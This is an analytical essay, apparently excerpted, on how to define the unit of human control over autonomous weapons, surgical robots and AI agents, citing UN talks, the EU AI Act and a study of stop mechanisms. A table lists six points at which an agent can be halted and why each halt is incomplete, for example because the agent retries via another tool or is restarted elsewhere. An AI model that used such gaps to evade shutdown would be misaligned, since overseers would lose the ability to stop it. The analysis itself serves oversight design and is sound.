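The narrowest unit of control is the release of force. At the United Nations, Estonia and Finland singled out the last interaction between a person and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* treats this interaction as the most important issue for a rule on human control. A rule that covered only the release would forbid a weapon that fires by itself, but it would allow an operator to press the button whenever a computer recommended it. Article 36 objected to this practice when it first campaigned for meaningful human control.

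The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has focused on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A rule that a person must select every target would allow a weapon to steer itself and time its own strike, but not to search for something to hit. It would also forbid defensive systems that many armies already use, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which can pick out incoming rockets and shoot them down.

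Article 36 chose the individual attack as the unit of control. On this view, a person may leave some details to the weapon, such as which of several tanks it hits, if they have adequate information and have judged the attack as a whole. The weapon may not go on to another fight under the same approval.

Dutch officials have defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan a mission. The weapon may then find and strike targets that nobody identified in advance, as long as it stays within the plan. This standard rules out little besides deploying a weapon without a plan.

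The widest unit of control is the weapon's whole life. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements in which developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen, commanders decide where and when to use the weapon, and operators guide it, watch it and end its attacks. Requiring control in this sense would exclude a weapon that nobody had tested properly, but might allow one that nobody supervises during a strike.

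### A munition that nobody can recall

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without further human involvement.

Suppose a smaller munition arrives over a district called North with 60 minutes of fuel. It dives on the first radar whose signal matches one on a stored list. The commander knows of three matching radars in North, all belonging to one air-defence battery, and has judged that a strike on any of them would be lawful. An operator watches the district on a live video link and can send the munition to South, an empty firing range 12 minutes away. The munition does not search for radars on the way. No command can call off a dive, disarm the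 warhead or bring the munition home. When the fuel runs out, the munition falls and explodes.

At minute 20 a truck carrying a fourth matching radar parks beside a clinic. The operator sees it and sends the munition to South, where it explodes without hurting anyone. If the truck had arrived at minute 50, the operator could have done nothing, because South drops out of reach at minute 48.

| Unit of control | Does the munition pass? | Reason |
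|---|---|---|
| Release of force | Yes if this means the launch, no if it means the dive | A person launches the munition, but it starts the dive by itself |
| Selection of a target | No | People chose a district and a type of radar, and the munition chooses the object |
| Individual attack | Partly, until minute 48 | The operator can judge the likely effects and send the munition away if they change |
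| Mission | Yes | The commander set the district, the type of target and the duration |
| Whole life | Perhaps | It depends on how well people tested it and why the designers left out a recall |

The operator's control over the individual attack is best described as partial, because the munition might dive on the truck before the operator noticed it. The operator can make a strike beside the clinic less likely but cannot rule it out.

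Whether people or the weapon selected a target depends on how finely one describes the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons distinguished in September 2026 between a class of targets and a "specific group", such as a particular formation, that the people responsible for the attack have themselves picked out. If the weapon selects which members of a class to strike, it still counts as autonomous. If an engineer limited the munition to the three radars of the known battery, people would apparently have selected the target, even though the munition would still select which of the three to hit. This small change would also protect the clinic, since the truck's radar is not one of the three.

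### The case for judging each attack

The best argument for a narrow unit comes from the laws of war. People planning an attack must decide whether the target is military, whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and what precautions they can take. The answers can change quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon instructed while the soldiers were on board might strike the bus after they had left.

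In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's representative said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. This is a sensible standard for a supervisor who can redirect a weapon but not stop it. When the operator sends the munition to an empty range at minute 20, it still explodes, but the operator has controlled the effects that matter.

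But an "attack" has no fixed size. When Britain and several other states ratified the 1977 treaty that contains many of these rules, they declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts. A commander might try to describe forty munitions circling over a province for a week as one attack. A single judgement at the start would then cover every strike, and control over each attack would be no narrower than control over a whole mission.

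Limits on area, time and the number of strikes keep the unit from growing in this way. The ICRC wanted the UN text to mention all three, though it acknowledged that the draft set no figure for the size of the area or the length of operation. Without figures, two armies could both comply even if one let a weapon operate for ten minutes over a single airfield and the other for a week over a province.

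### The case for deciding earlier

Defenders of a wide unit doubt that anyone can judge each attack as it happens. Singapore's delegate cited air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and a person may have no chance to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the system, without supervising every stage. Britain's delegate warned that a rule focused on a single point in a weapon's life could miss other important forms of control.

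Just Security suggests that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. They tire, trust the machine too readily and may face events too fast to follow. A commander who limits a weapon to one area, one kind of target and a short period may protect civilians better than an operator with an abort button. Wood relies on the same kind of advance limits to defend weapons that nobody can influence after launch.

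The experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous commands put to them support this doubt about operators. But someone who decides early can use only the information available at the time. The commander who planned the flight over North could not have known that a truck would park beside the clinic 20 minutes later. Just Security concedes that commanders rarely know how an environment will change and that no testing can predict every outcome. The quality of an advance decision therefore depends on the limits that come with it. A district may change very little in five minutes but a great deal in the nine hours that a Harpy can fly.

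A whole-life requirement can also leave each person with only a small share of responsibility. The engineer who chose the list of radar signals, the official who approved the tests and the commander who picked the district all exercised judgement, yet perhaps none of them considered a radar beside a clinic. Bangladesh's delegate worried that a reference to "indirect" control could make human involvement remote or procedural. Just Security proposes that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when. That would help, but states would then have to name particular decisions, which again means choosing narrower units.

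### Amoroso and Tamburrini's differentiated model

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to seek one formula for every weapon, because any such formula will be either too permissive or too restrictive. They consider the Dutch approach too permissive. It may work when commanders know the targets in advance, but it offers little help with targets that appear during a mission, and it leaves the weapon free to act among civilians after launch. A strict rule about every strike would be too restrictive, because it would treat a gun that shoots down incoming rockets like a weapon that hunts for people in a city.

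Their alternative begins with what human control is for. A person should be able to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, somebody should be accountable, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They would turn these aims into "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

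| Level | What the person and the machine do | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the targets and starts every attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | For targets that people mapped in advance, or for new targets in a structured setting where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians |
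| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it and abort | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

The default is L1 or L2, and states could allow L3 or L4 only through internationally agreed exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend this caution on the grounds that people know little about how such weapons will behave in war. Anything that makes a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, counts in favour of L1 or L2.

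The invented munition would therefore be unlawful under their default, and its loitering would make an exception hard to justify. It also fits awkwardly on their scale. The operator cannot abort a dive, which rules out L4, but can still move the munition, which rules out L5. The scale has no level for supervisors who can redirect a weapon but cannot stop it. One could be added, but its place in the order would depend on where the operator could send the weapon. An operator who can send it to an empty range can protect civilians almost as well as one who can abort the attack, but an operator who can only choose between two towns cannot.

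Amoroso and Tamburrini vary the level of control far more openly than its unit. All five levels describe who selects targets and who starts attacks. Yet they accept L3 for mapped targets because people have, in effect, already made the targeting decisions during planning, so in that case the relevant decision is made at the level of the mission. They also want a treaty to have separate parts on training, design and use, which extends control to the rest of the weapon's life. They seem right to combine units, but their model would be clearer if they stated which unit each rule applied to.

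The default also has a practical drawback. Until states agreed on an exception, it would prohibit Iron Dome and similar defences that few people object to. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions will win over states that dislike a uniform rule, but a state that already owns such a system may not want to depend on every other state's permission to use it.

### The American directive

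Directive 3000.09 sets the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Both the 2012 version and the version dated 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites in a paper on target selection, require that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive uses more than one unit of control. It defines an autonomous weapon by target selection, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. Its main requirement concerns "the use of force", which could mean one shot or a long operation. Another provision concerns the engagement, which the weapon should complete within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it should end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must also review many autonomous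 weapons before formal development and again before first use, and these reviews cover part of the weapon's life.

An American official could decide that launching the hypothetical munition and watching its video link was an "appropriate" level of judgement. Showing that the munition met the provision on engagements would be harder, because its warhead stays live until it explodes and it cannot end an attack that goes wrong. The flexible wording lets the department treat a missile defence system differently from a drone that hunts for targets, as Amoroso and Tamburrini would, but it also lets the department decide what is appropriate.

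### The UN negotiations

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. It applied this idea to several units:

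- For the attack, it prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
- For the operation, it asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- For the whole life of the weapon, it asked states to ensure human judgement and control throughout.

The draft also asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, or that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The invented munition fails this test because it can do none of these things. But sending the munition to an empty range at minute 20 protects the clinic as well as switching it off would. A drafter who cared about effects could accept redirection as an alternative, provided a safe destination stayed within reach for the whole flight. The munition would still fail, because it has no safe destination within reach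 after minute 48.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon: a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The unit of control here is the targeting of a single target.

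What counts as the system is less clear. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! describes a hypothetical network in which one sensor detects a possible target, a separate program checks it and another machine fires. The parts may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. An inspector required to check a weapon throughout its life would then not know which combination to check.

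The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The dispute over word order was partly about the unit of control. Israel's delegate said the old phrase could lead people to think it required ongoing human control while a weapon operates. Portugal wanted the text to make clear that control is inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful fighting may require.

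Pakistan had offered a clearer distinction a year earlier, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean news magazine article. Judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful, and control means being able to carry out that judgement by starting an attack, suspending one under way, or changing its method or target. On this account, the operator who sends the munition to South exercises control even if they cannot stop it.

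한겨레21 found that the final report omitted many safeguards from the chair's draft of June 2026, including the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, the limit on the number of engagements, and a clause against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The report also dropped the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

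These deletions affect more than one unit of control. Without the ban on unpredictable effects, the report contains less about the individual attack, and without a limit on engagements, one operation can include any number of strikes. The deleted clause on manufacturing applied to an early stage of a weapon's life, though the chair told the later meeting that the report still contained measures for various stages. He also said that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Compliance is a purpose and does not specify the unit of control, so a state that judges each attack and a state that judges only the mission can both claim to meet the requirement.

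Some states evidently intend to use this freedom. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the report does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

The treaty's members held a review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

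### Gestures, tasks and procedures in surgery

Engineers also divide surgery into units of different sizes. A gesture is a single movement, such as pushing a needle through tissue. A task, such as closing a wound, consists of many gestures, and a procedure, such as replacing a knee, consists of many tasks. A surgical robot's degree of autonomy depends on which of these units one grades.

Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records, found 49 robots and graded each on a five-level scale:

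| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a surgeon who stays in control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Carries out a particular task that the surgeon starts | 3 (6%) |
| 3 | Also plans how to do the task, and the surgeon approves the plan | 4 (8%) |
| 4 and 5 | Makes decisions about a procedure, with supervision at level 4 and without it at level 5 | 0 |

The unit of control grows from a task at levels 2 and 3 to a procedure at levels 4 and 5. A robot that performs one small task perfectly without supervision therefore has no obvious place on the scale. It is more independent than level 3 describes, but it controls much less of the operation than a level 4 robot would.

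Consider a robot that shapes the bone for a new knee. Before the operation, software proposes which bone to remove, and the surgeon corrects and approves the plan. The surgeon then opens the knee and fixes the leg in place. The robot cuts the bone while the surgeon watches with a stop button, and the surgeon fits the implant and closes the wound. The same robot earns three different grades:

| Unit | Who does what | Reasonable grade |
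|---|---|---|
| Gesture: one pass of the cutter | The robot moves the cutter without a hand guiding it | Full autonomy |
| Task: shaping the bone | The robot follows a plan that the surgeon approved and can interrupt | Conditional autonomy, level 3 |
| Procedure: replacing the knee | The surgeon does most of the work and makes the medical decisions | Assistance, level 1 |

A manufacturer could advertise the first grade to investors and the last to nervous patients, and both would be accurate. The choice of unit may also help explain why Gumbs and colleagues put laser eye surgery at level 4 of a similar scale. In some of these operations, the surgeon still removes the tissue by hand after the laser cuts it loose, so the whole procedure would get a lower grade.

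Few people would demand that a surgeon approve every pass of the cutter. The plan covers one patient, whose leg stays in place while the robot works, so the surgeon's approval still fits the situation when the cutter reaches the bone. If the leg slips, the surgeon can stop the robot, which usually leaves the patient stable, and then measure the bone again or finish by hand. A strike on a mapped radar site a few minutes after a commander has checked it is fairly similar, except that nobody can repair a mistaken strike. A munition that circles for an hour over a district where people live is much less like the knee operation. The scene may change after the commander approves the mission, and after minute 48 the operator has nowhere safe to send the munition.

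## Writing the controlled process into an oversight requirement

UN delegates could leave the unit of control open because they were writing a report. A law that requires companies to put a supervisor in control has to be more specific about that unit, because engineers must build a system that meets the requirement and inspectors must check that it does.

The best-known law of this kind is the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

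### Article 14 and the "safe state"

*Article 14* of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, a company cannot comply just by writing a procedure for someone to check the output, because the system itself has to make the check possible.

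The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of powers that the overseer must have, which includes the power to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. The overseer must also be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state".

It is unclear whether a supervisor who can only redirect a system has this second power. On one reading, intervening and interrupting are alternatives, and only an interruption has to end in a safe halt. Redirection would then be enough, since it is a way of intervening. On the other reading, an intervention must also end in a safe halt. An explanatory passage in the Act, which Perez quotes, supports the first reading because it mentions deciding "if, when and how to intervene" separately from stopping the system. Article 14 also requires these powers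 only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

If the Act applied to the delivery drone, its supervisor would meet the requirement on either reading until minute 20. An order to fly to a landing site is an intervention, and it also brings the drone to a safe halt. The halt takes at least ten minutes, but Article 14 sets no time limit. After minute 20, the two readings give different results. The supervisor may still be able to choose which street the drone falls on, which is literally intervening in its operation but hardly fulfils the article's aim. Redirection should therefore count as compliance only while the supervisor can still direct the system to a safe state.

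Perez finds that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. Most people would agree on what "safe state" means for a drone, but its meaning for a software agent depends on what "the system" includes.

### What "the system" includes

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. This plainly covers the language model in an agent and the program that runs it. It is less clear whether the definition covers an ordinary mail service that the agent uses, since the service infers nothing. If the agent passes work to another company's agent, the second agent is arguably a separate AI system for which the other company is responsible.

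Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three tacit assumptions: people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, its risks then stay fairly stable, and each company has a clear role. All three hold less well for agents. For example, when an agent chooses its own tools, the number of companies involved may change from day to day.

Perez lists six sites at which somebody could halt an agent:

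| Site of the halt | Why the halt is incomplete |
|---|---|
| The model | Other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools | The agent may try again or find another tool |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Somebody can start the program elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
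| The processors in those servers | Existing export controls cover buying processors, not running them |
| The electricity supply | The cut may damage the records, and outside effects remain |

Different companies usually control these sites, so one company could truthfully report that it had halted "the system" while the process people were worried about kept running.

The Act also divides the power to stop a system among four parties: the human overseer, the company using the system, the company that supplied it, and a public authority. Perez points out that the Act fixes the order in which these parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes over the supplier's duties, even if the supplier still runs the model. The duty to act can therefore pass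 to a company less able to stop the system.

### When Article 14 will apply

Article 14 did not yet bind anyone in December 2026, because an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

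The amendment explains that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess high-risk systems. The delay gives standards writers time to define a safe state and decide where a system ends. But even after 2027, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and an agent that only pays a company's bills would probably not be high-risk.

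### Stopping requirements in other laws

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stopping requirement, which lets an authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires a developer to build in the ability to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

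This proportion depends on how one counts laws. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and none of them requires a company to end a conversation. Counting them as one instrument would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding requirement from about 18 to 25 percent.

The seven also differ in what they stop. Only the EU's Act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law cover stopping a system in operation, and the rest mainly cover stopping a service or its use. In California, for example, a supplier must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to disclose that its output comes from AI. The system keeps running for everyone else. The Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the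 recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. None of the seven specifies the order in which to halt the parts of a system or fully specifies what to preserve, though one of the Chinese measures requires the company to keep the relevant records.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is more exact. It separates four powers: stopping a model's output, ending access to the model, suspending an identified pattern of use, and shutting the system down. Suspending a pattern of use would let an authority stop one dangerous use without affecting the rest. But the bill had not become law when Perez wrote, and it does not specify the order in which to use the powers.

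### What 1,400 incidents show about stopping

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to investigate how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. For each incident, the models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and, in the harder cases, by personal judgement. This left 1,213 incidents in which AI was central.

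In 972 of the incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made most of the 241 stops, and only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. For agentic systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

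These classifications are uncertain. In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only 60 percent. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were hard or important, and changed the coding of five.

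The high share of legal gaps depends partly on a coding rule that classed harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent. The rule cannot explain the opposite result for agentic systems, though that result is based on only 35 cases.

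Perez also had to decide which process a stop interrupts. A security robot at a California shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already complete. Perez counted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes as a stop, although the harm from those crashes was also complete. The first decision makes sense if the process is a single collision, and the second if it is the continued use of a type of aircraft. Defining the process at the same scale throughout might give a different total of stops.

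The 80 percent figure also doesn't estimate how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a harm that somebody quietly prevents is less likely to reach the database. The study gives firmer support to the narrower claim that a stop button inside the machine is only one way of stopping it, and was the least common way in the recorded cases.

### The order that Anthropic could not carry out precisely

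On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Perez writes, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

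The order required that US citizens keep their access and other people lose it. Anthropic could only give access to everyone or to nobody. The manager of the parcel drones faced the same problem with Ana's and Ben's gardens. Users whom the order did not concern lost a service because Anthropic's control over access was too coarse.

Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after it had trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block a known method of bypassing the safeguards. The government had cited this method as the reason for its order. The classifier distinguishes between requests rather than people, which Anthropic could enforce and which was closer to the danger the government had described. An authority that writes a stop order in advance can avoid the problem by first finding out which cases the company's controls can separate.

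### Stating the scope of control

In an early proposal for setting such limits in advance, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked designers to specify the domain in which a system should operate, including the morally significant situations it may encounter. This extends a practice from automated driving, in which engineers state the conditions a car can handle, such as motorways in dry weather.

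Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, derives nine principles from work on weapons, driving and health care. One requires anyone applying meaningful human control to state how far the system extends and to identify its sub-systems and the interactions between them. Others require clear roles for the person and the machine, built-in safeguards, and design changes when an evaluation finds faults. Calvert's framework places the machine, its user and any remote supervisor at the centre, designers and trainers in the next layer, and regulators and the public in the outermost layer.

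For the drone, an operating domain would specify the airspace and the weather, and Calvert's principle would add the battery, the radio link and whoever runs the landing sites. An inspector would then know what the system includes, but not that the supervisor has to act by minute 12.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 came closer to including the timing of control. Their guidance on agents calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also makes whoever controls the agent's surroundings responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. But another part requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely at any point. No designer can provide this for a drone at minute 25, or for a message that somebody has already read.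 Defined intervention points are a more realistic standard, as long as the definition includes when each one closes.

### A specification of the controlled process

These proposals can be combined with the points of no return and contrasts on which control depends. The specification that follows is a synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. The drafter begins by stating the purpose of control, which determines which outcomes matter, and then answers seven questions:

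1. Which event begins the controlled process, and which event ends it?
2. Which outcomes must the supervisor be able to tell apart?
3. What can the supervisor do at each stage?
4. What is the last moment for each of these interventions?
5. What continues after a halt, and when is the result a safe state?
6. Who holds each power, what happens if that person does not act, and who may restart the system?
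7. How will somebody test whether the supervisor can use these powers in time?

The drafter also has to choose the granularity. A workable rule is to begin a new stage whenever a power expires or passes to somebody else, or when the system has an effect that nobody can easily reverse. Two outcomes need separate entries if the purpose gives people a reason to prefer one to the other. A new stage of the drone's flight therefore begins when the drone can no longer reach the middle landing site, but not when its wing flaps move.

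### The specification for the drone

Suppose the purpose is to keep people on the ground safe. The earlier assumptions about closures still hold, and the supervisor again needs two minutes to respond.

| Question | Answer for the drone |
|---|---|
| Beginning and end | From the request to take off until the drone stands on a landing site with its motor off |
| Outcomes | Landing at an open site, landing at a closed site, landing elsewhere |
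| Interventions | Before take-off, refusing the flight; while the drone circles, sending it to any site within reach; once it heads for a site, none |
| Last moments | Take-off for refusing the flight; minutes 5, 12 and 20 for the farthest, middle and nearest sites; minute 12 for being safe against a closure |
| After a halt order | The drone flies for another 10 to 25 minutes and is in a safe state only after it has landed |
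| Who holds the power | The remote supervisor; at minute 11 the flight computer heads for the nearest open site if no order has come; a manager approves the next flight |
| Test | Staff simulate closures at times the supervisor does not know, delay the battery reading by two minutes and cut the radio link |

The three open sites count as one outcome here because all of them keep people safe. A customer waiting for a parcel beside the middle site would need them listed as separate outcomes.

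The table shows that the supervisor has less time to act than the battery life implies. The flight computer takes over at minute 11, so an alarm has to sound by minute 9. The table also shows that the supervisor can do nothing once the drone has headed for a site, so the plan works only if no site closes after that. If the town doubts that the sites will stay open, it should require a drone that can divert on the way.

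### The specification for a payment agent

The second case is a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads the invoices, drafts a list of payments and submits it to the bank at 15:00. The bank sends the money at 17:00. If an invoice is in dollars, the agent first buys dollars from a currency dealer, whose own agent confirms the trade immediately.

The purpose of control is to ensure that the company pays only those it owes. The process begins when an invoice arrives and ends when the right supplier has the money or the company has it back. The finance officer who supervises the agent has to distinguish a correct payment from one of the wrong amount, one to the wrong recipient and no payment at all. Overpaying a regular supplier is usually easy to correct, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

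| Stage | What the finance officer can do | Last moment | What continues if the agent halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the list | Correct or remove a payment | 15:00 | Nothing, though some invoices may become overdue |
| Buying dollars | Refuse the purchase | The dealer's confirmation | Any confirmed trade, which the company can only offset by selling the dollars, perhaps at a loss |
| Waiting at the bank | Cancel a payment with the bank | 17:00 | Every payment on the list |
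| After the bank has sent the money | Ask the recipient to return it | None that the officer can rely on | The payment itself |

Between 15:00 and 17:00 the officer can still prevent a wrong payment, but only through the bank, so a stop button on the agent is not enough. The officer needs separate access to the company's account, and so does a deputy who can act when the officer is away. The process is in a safe state when the agent has halted, no unchecked payment is waiting at the bank and no request to the dealer is unanswered.

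The requirement also needs a rule for restarting the agent, because an agent that halted while sending the list could pay every supplier twice when it resumes. The officer should compare the agent's records with the bank's before letting the agent continue.

To test the arrangement, an auditor could hide an invoice with a false account number among the real ones and see whether the officer notices it before 15:00. On another day, the auditor could stop the agent at 15:30 and time how long the officer takes to cancel the waiting payments.

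### Requirements that are too coarse or too fine

A coarse requirement for the same company might be that a person must be able to stop the payment system at any time. At 10:00, an inspector presses the stop button, sees the agent stop and approves the system. A week later, the officer discovers a false payment at 15:30 and presses the same button. The agent stops, but the bank still sends the money at 17:00. The company could instead interpret "the payment system" as its whole bank account and freeze that. This would block the false payment but also the staff's wages, much as Anthropic's US customers lost access because of an order about foreigners.

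A requirement can also be too fine-grained, such as one that a person must approve every action the agent takes. If the company receives 40 invoices a day and the agent uses a tool six times for each, the officer faces 240 requests. At 33 seconds each, the median for the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the requests would take more than two hours a day, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end.

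All this checking might still miss the fraud. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number in one step, because of a forged letter, and pays the invoice in another. Updating an address book and paying a known supplier each look harmless. The specification points to a different check, in which the officer approves the whole list once, shortly before 15:00, with every supplier whose account number has changed marked on it. Checking three marked suppliers carefully would take less than two minutes at the speed of the experiment, plus the time to telephone them.

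The same errors are possible with the drone. A rule that the supervisor must be able to end the flight would allow a button that cuts the motor over the town. If the rule instead required the supervisor to approve every movement of the wing flaps, the drone would crash within seconds.

### Would detail lead to box-ticking?

A company could answer all seven questions without making anything safer, and an inspector might only check that no answer was missing. Detailed rules can also encourage companies to follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Perez recounts how a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that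 finding. But the Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention what the company did.

The specification partly protects against box-ticking. Because it states a purpose, an inspector has a written reason to reject an arrangement that fits the seven answers but still lets money go to a fraudster. The last question also requires a test result rather than a description, namely whether the officer catches the planted invoice in time. Leaving out the details would not prevent box-ticking, because a requirement that "a person can stop the system" is even easier to meet on paper.

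Under the AI Act, the supplier writes the instructions for a high-risk system, and the company using it watches for danger based on those instructions. Perez objects that the Act gives the company using the system no independent means of finding risks that the supplier has missed. This objection still applies if that company designs its own test, so somebody outside both companies should choose the planted errors and the time of the test, and should vary them so that staff can't prepare for a particular error.

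### Keeping the specification up to date

A specification also goes out of date when the company retrains the agent or gives it a new tool, or when the bank changes its closing time. Because a law that listed tools and deadlines would need constant amendment, legislators could instead put the seven questions in the law and require each company to keep its answers current. Leaving detail until later can cause delays, as it did with Article 14, when the high-risk rules had to wait partly for technical standards. But a company already knows when its bank sends payments, so it can record that without waiting for a European standard.

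Companies may forget to revise their answers, or find it convenient not to. A designer can make skipping revisions harder by having an ordinary program block every tool that the current specification doesn't list. The agent cannot use a new tool until somebody has worked out what the tool does and how long its effects remain reversible. The block would not catch an old tool that starts to behave differently, such as a calendar program that starts sending invitations automatically, so the company would also have to repeat its tests periodically.

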